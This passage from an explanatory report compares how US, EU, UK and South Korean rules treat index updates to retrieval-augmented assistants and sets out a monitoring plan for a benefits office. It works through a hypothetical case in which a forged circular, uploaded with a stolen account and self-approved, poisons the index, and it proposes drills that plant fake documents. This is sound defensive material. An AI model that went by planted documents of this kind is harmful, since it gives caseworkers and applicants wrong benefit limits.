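The duty to explain results is worded more narrowly. As far as technically possible, the operator must be able to explain the final result, the main criteria behind it and, in outline, the training data. A doctor trying to understand a recommended antibiotic dose would learn almost nothing from an outline of the training data, but would find nearly the whole explanation in the retrieved guideline. An operator can argue that the guideline is one of the "main criteria", which seems the sensible reading.

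Article 32 of the Act expressly requires monitoring of and response to safety incidents, but it applies only to systems trained with very large amounts of computing power. A small model connected to an index of guidelines would not meet that threshold, even if hospitals across Seoul used it.

It is also unclear who is responsible for documents that a customer adds. The duties fall on an "AI business operator", which ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* defines as any entity in business related to the AI industry. The company that sells the assistant clearly qualifies, but a hospital that only uses it and uploads its own protocols may not. The ministry's guidelines help interpret the Act, but they are not binding and will probably change.

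### The same update under different rules

All these regimes let the company decide what counts as a safe index update. The FDA can reject the company's criteria in advance, but it does not set a standard number of test questions or a maximum age for a guideline. The rules also mostly refer to training data, so the index is covered by broader terms such as "related systems", "information", "assets" or "risk".

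The rules differ much more on what has to happen before an update goes live. The table compares two updates to the antibiotic assistant, assuming that it is a regulated medical device in the US and a high-risk system in the EU. One update changes a dose in a guideline for adults. The other adds guidelines for children, whom the original product did not cover.

| Rules | New dose for adults | First guidelines for children |
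|---|---|---|
| US device law | Release under an authorised change plan; otherwise possibly a new application | Probably a new application, because the plan covers only adults |
| EU AI Act | No new assessment if the company planned for such updates | Probably a substantial modification |
| UK code | Check the source and record the version | New security tests recommended, if the update is "major" |
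| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Follow the risk management plan | Revise the plan and the supporting documents |

US and EU rules differ most on the dose change. Under the AI Act, the software company could set the limits for a comparable update to the benefits assistant in its own assessment. The antibiotic company would need the FDA to agree to its limits first, and if it later found that 300 questions were too few or too many, it might need permission to change the number.

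## What would a monitoring plan for a retrieval-augmented system contain?

Since none of these laws sets alarm thresholds, the software company and the benefits office have to choose their own. Under the AI Act, the company writes the monitoring plan, but the office has the documents and the caseworkers, so it has to carry out much of the plan.

The plan below gives most of the work to the office's document officer, who looks after its circulars, and the company's duty engineer. The thresholds are examples for an office that indexes official documents every night. The AI Act duties in the last column apply from 2 December 2027.

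| Signal | Failure it shows | How often | Example threshold | Who acts | First action | Legal duty served |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unapproved writes to the index | Forged or altered documents | At every write | One | Document officer | Quarantine the passage | AI Act, Article 15(5): resistance to manipulation |
| Sudden rise of a new passage | Poisoning, duplicates | Daily | More than 20 retrievals a day in its first week | Document officer | Look for the document in the ministry's register | AI Act, Articles 15(5) and 72 |
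| Index lag | Stale passages | Daily, for each source | More than 36 hours for official documents | Duty engineer | Start the update by hand | AI Act, Article 15(1): accuracy; Article 26(4): relevant input data |
| Recall on reference questions | Drift, crowded-out documents, mismatched embeddings | Before and after each update | A fall of more than 1 percentage point, or any miss on a benefit rate | Duty engineer | Keep the previous index in use | AI Act, Article 15(1) |
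| Corrected ungrounded rate | A change in the model, the questions or the retrieval | Daily | Above 7.2%, if 4% is normal | Duty engineer | Rerun the stored prompts | AI Act, Article 72: monitoring |
| Permission failures | Users can reach files they may not read | Daily, with test accounts | One | Duty engineer and data protection officer | Block the affected source | GDPR: security of personal data |
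| User complaints | Wrong answers that look well supported | As they arrive | Three on one subject in a week, or one about a benefit rate | Document officer | Look up the rule in the official source | AI Act, Article 26(5): monitoring by the deployer |

### Setting the thresholds

Some thresholds can be set without statistics. A single unapproved write is a fault, and so is a single confidential file that the wrong account can open. The limit for index lag follows from the update schedule, because a lag of 36 hours means at least one nightly update has failed.

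For the other signals, the office needs a baseline, which it can get by recording each signal for about two months of normal use. Suppose the model judge flags 8% of answers on average, and the daily figure has a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. A common rule is then

threshold = average + 3 × standard deviation = 8% + 3 × 0.8% = 10.4%

After correction for the judge's errors, a flagged rate of 10.4% means that about 7.2% of answers are ungrounded. If the daily figures follow a bell curve, chance alone will set off this alarm about once in 740 days. An alarm set at two standard deviations would go off by chance once in 44 days. The office has to measure the standard deviation, because calculating it from the sample size would give only 0.4 percentage points and leave out the variation caused by changes in what caseworkers ask about.

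Complaints are too rare for this rule. Suppose the office sorts questions into 50 subjects and receives ten complaints a week, spread evenly. By chance, two complaints in the same week would share a subject nearly once a week, but three would do so only about once every four months. A fall in complaints does not show that answers have improved. One participant in the workshops that Rao and colleagues held for NIST expected people to ignore automatic feedback requests unless they were unhappy.

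For new passages, the threshold can depend on how many the document officer can check. If the officer can check three a day, the office sets the threshold at the number of retrievals that about three new passages a day exceeded during the baseline. A forgery aimed at a common question should stand out among new passages, since the average passage is retrieved only once in eight days. Genuine new circulars will also trigger this alarm, but the officer can confirm them by checking the register.

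If the index already contains an expired circular during the two-month baseline period, the thresholds will be set as if its effects were normal, so the office should first check every benefit rate against the register.

### An alarm on a Tuesday morning

Suppose the daily report on a Tuesday in 2028 shows that a passage added on Friday evening filled 43 places in Monday's retrieval results. The passage comes from a circular that gives the income limit for a two-person household as €1,900. The check for unapproved writes raised no alarm because the file had an approval. At 8:00 the document officer searches the ministry's register and finds no such circular.

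The officer immediately calls the duty engineer, the data protection officer and the incident lead, a manager who is allowed to switch off the assistant without asking anyone else. The data protection officer needs to know because whoever uploaded the file may have used a stolen account, and that account can also open case notes. If an intruder read any, the office may have to report a data breach.

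At 8:15 the incident lead switches off all answers about benefit rules because the attacker may have planted more than one circular. Caseworkers look up limits on the ministry's website instead. The engineer blocks the account, pauses index updates and the deletion of old logs, and copies the index, source folder, logs and stored answers.

The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) from CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, recommends making such copies before containing an attack. It also recommends keeping the original answers, because a model may not produce the same text again. But its sample procedure for poisoned tags in a RAG system starts by removing the item from the index, has no step for copying anything, and records the incident only at the end. An office that followed this procedure could lose evidence. If the office switches off the answers first, the engineer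 can make the copies without any caseworker receiving the wrong limit in the meantime.

At 9:30 nobody knows whether the office has refused anyone because of the forgery. The company therefore sends the market surveillance authority a short first notice before it changes the index. The engineer then quarantines the passage, its source file and everything else from the same account since Friday.

By noon a search of the logs has found 45 answers whose prompts contained the forged passage. Six led to draft refusals, and the office has sent none of them. Since the forgery has harmed nobody, the company tells the authority that there is no serious incident. According to the access log, the thief opened no case notes, and the data protection officer records this.

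The engineer also finds the cause. The thief had the password of an employee authorized to approve circulars, and the software let that employee approve their own upload. Allowing self-approval is a fault in the product, so the company has to correct it and warn the other cities.

The incident lead switches the answers back on at 15:00, after the system has passed the reference questions and retrieved the genuine circular for several wordings of the question about the limit. For the next two weeks, the alarm for new passages goes off at 10 retrievals a day instead of 20. CoSAI recommends this kind of closer monitoring during recovery, and also recommends trying to repeat the attack and holding a review within one to two weeks.

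The office closes the case at that review if staff have corrected the six drafts, a repeat of the attack has failed, and every remaining task has an owner and a date. The record should contain the time of each decision and who made it, the hashes of the copies, the 45 answers and what happened to each, and the change to the approval rule. The forgery affected one full working day. If the office had checked this signal only weekly, the forgery could have affected about 200 answers.

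### What the company cannot see

In this example the company's engineer could open the index and the logs, but a city that runs the assistant on its own servers may not allow that, and the law may not either. According to a paper that Rao and colleagues cite, logs may contain personal data that nobody can legally share without consent, and promises to business customers can also block sharing.

The company can instead deliver its tests as software that runs at the office. The reference questions, the model judge and the permission tests can all run there, and only totals have to leave the office. A daily report could contain recall, the lag of each source, the flagged rate, the number of complaints by subject, and the versions of both models. It should leave out any count below about ten, because a single complaint about aid for wheelchair users could identify someone in a small city.

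The office can also share hashes of official documents. If 39 cities have the same hash for a national circular and the fortieth has a different one, somebody should check that city's copy. The difference may be harmless, for example if staff scanned a paper version. The office should not share hashes of case notes, since an outsider could guess the text of a short note and confirm the guess by comparing hashes.

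Totals show that something has changed but rarely why, so the company will sometimes need real examples. The office's staff can pick ten answers and either remove the personal details or let the engineer look at the answers on the office's screen.

Software can catch only some of the personal information in users' questions. GOV.UK Chat is a RAG assistant from the UK's Government Digital Service (GDS) that answers the public's questions from official guidance. According to GDS's *GOV.UK Chat*, the software rejects any question in which it finds patterns such as phone numbers, email addresses or card numbers. This check would miss most names and family circumstances. Rejecting questions would also not suit caseworkers, who have to ask about particular applicants. GDS's rules for the stored text are easier to copy. It keeps questions and answers for 12 months, and only authorised members of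 its AI team can read them.

### About 40 hours a month

The plan's main cost is the time of people who know the rules. If a check takes 5 minutes and a complaint 15, the office needs roughly these hours each month:

- 10 hours to approve about 120 changes to official documents
- 5 hours to check three new passages each working day
- 11 hours to look into ten complaints a week
- 15 hours to review random answers, at 550 a quarter

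That comes to 41 hours, or about a quarter of a full-time job. These times are assumptions, and a complicated household could easily take half an hour. The estimate also leaves out labelling the answers needed to correct the judge. Labelling 2,000 answers would take 167 hours, though not every month. If 40 cities use the same judge and model on similar questions, they can split the labelling, at about four hours each.

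An office with three caseworkers cannot spare a quarter of a post, and statistical alarms would be much less useful there. With 50 questions a day, random variation gives the flagged rate a standard deviation of 3.8 percentage points, which raises the alarm threshold of three standard deviations to 19.5%. The true share of ungrounded answers would have to rise from 4% to about 19% before the flagged rate typically reached that threshold. The company can pool the rates from several small offices to detect a change in the language model, but this would not reveal a fault in one city's documents.

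A small office should keep the checks on its own documents that need no statistics. It can block unapproved writes, compare its circulars with the ministry's list and check every complaint against the official source. The company can run the permission tests automatically.

### Do such plans find faults or produce paperwork?

Many people who work with monitoring plans suspect that the plans become paperwork. One participant in the NIST workshops asked how anyone could trust internal compliance monitoring "when there are many compliance failures". Others mentioned weak incentives to report incidents and uncertainty about what to do once a monitor finds an anomaly. These are opinions, but the workshops included about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies.

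Research on monitoring tools gives this suspicion some support. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 sources, 78 of which presented a method or tool. Forty-five of the 78 contained no formal evaluation, and only nine evaluated monitoring in live use. No source covered the whole system from incoming data to the effect on users. Everything on retrieval quality in RAG came from non-academic sources, such as companies' descriptions of their own products.

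The tools in the review mostly automate detection and alerts, while people still have to investigate and respond. An office could therefore buy a tool and describe it in its plan but have nobody to act on the alerts. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) is about the gap between measuring a product and improving it. It is based on interviews with 19 people who build products on language models and lack dedicated infrastructure for evaluating them.

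Most teams seem to monitor their systems, but many are slow to find and fix faults. Naveed, Grundy and colleagues surveyed 91 practitioners in 11 countries for *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025). They found that 77% monitored their systems in use, and about 40% needed from three days to more than a week to find and fix a fault. One respondent considered generic monitors unworkable for RAG because the answers differ so much between fields.

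About 75% of the respondents who monitored had encountered faults, compared with just under half of those who did not. Monitoring may have revealed faults that other teams missed, but some teams may have started monitoring only after finding a fault. The sample is also far from representative, since the researchers recruited many participants through LinkedIn and more than a third lived in Pakistan.

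The best evidence that monitoring finds faults in a public service comes from GOV.UK Chat. GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that more than 10,000 people asked it 26,000 questions in two pilots. Staff scored 1,084 questions and answers by hand in the first pilot and reviewed the answers to 1,338 questions in the second. If each took five minutes, the work would have taken about 200 hours.

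In the first pilot, GDS found that the assistant sometimes gave no answer because of how people had phrased their questions. GDS made it ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous, and it now answers 88% of the questions within its scope. Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest test to 90%. Monitoring does not explain all of this improvement, because GDS also switched to better language models. The figures also come from GDS's assessment of its own product. GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes reading conversation logs and failed answers, alongside automatic scores, as central to improving the assistant.

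A check can also flag too many questions to be useful as an alarm. Joshi and colleagues ran their audit on 200 live questions from each of two working systems, and for practically every question it found at least one topic that the original search had missed. The audit is therefore better suited to deciding which documents to add.

These cases suggest that monitoring works when people read real answers and have the authority to change the system. None of the studies compares organisations with and without a written plan, so it is unknown whether the plan itself helps.

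An office can test its plan with drills. CoSAI recommends quarterly exercises, as well as technical drills that measure response times. In one quarter, the company could upload a circular about an invented benefit without approval, which should trigger the first alarm in the table within minutes. In the next, a manager could secretly approve a similar file, and test accounts could ask about the benefit 25 times in a day. The office then measures how many hours pass before somebody quarantines the file. If it is still in the index a week later, the plan is not working in practice.
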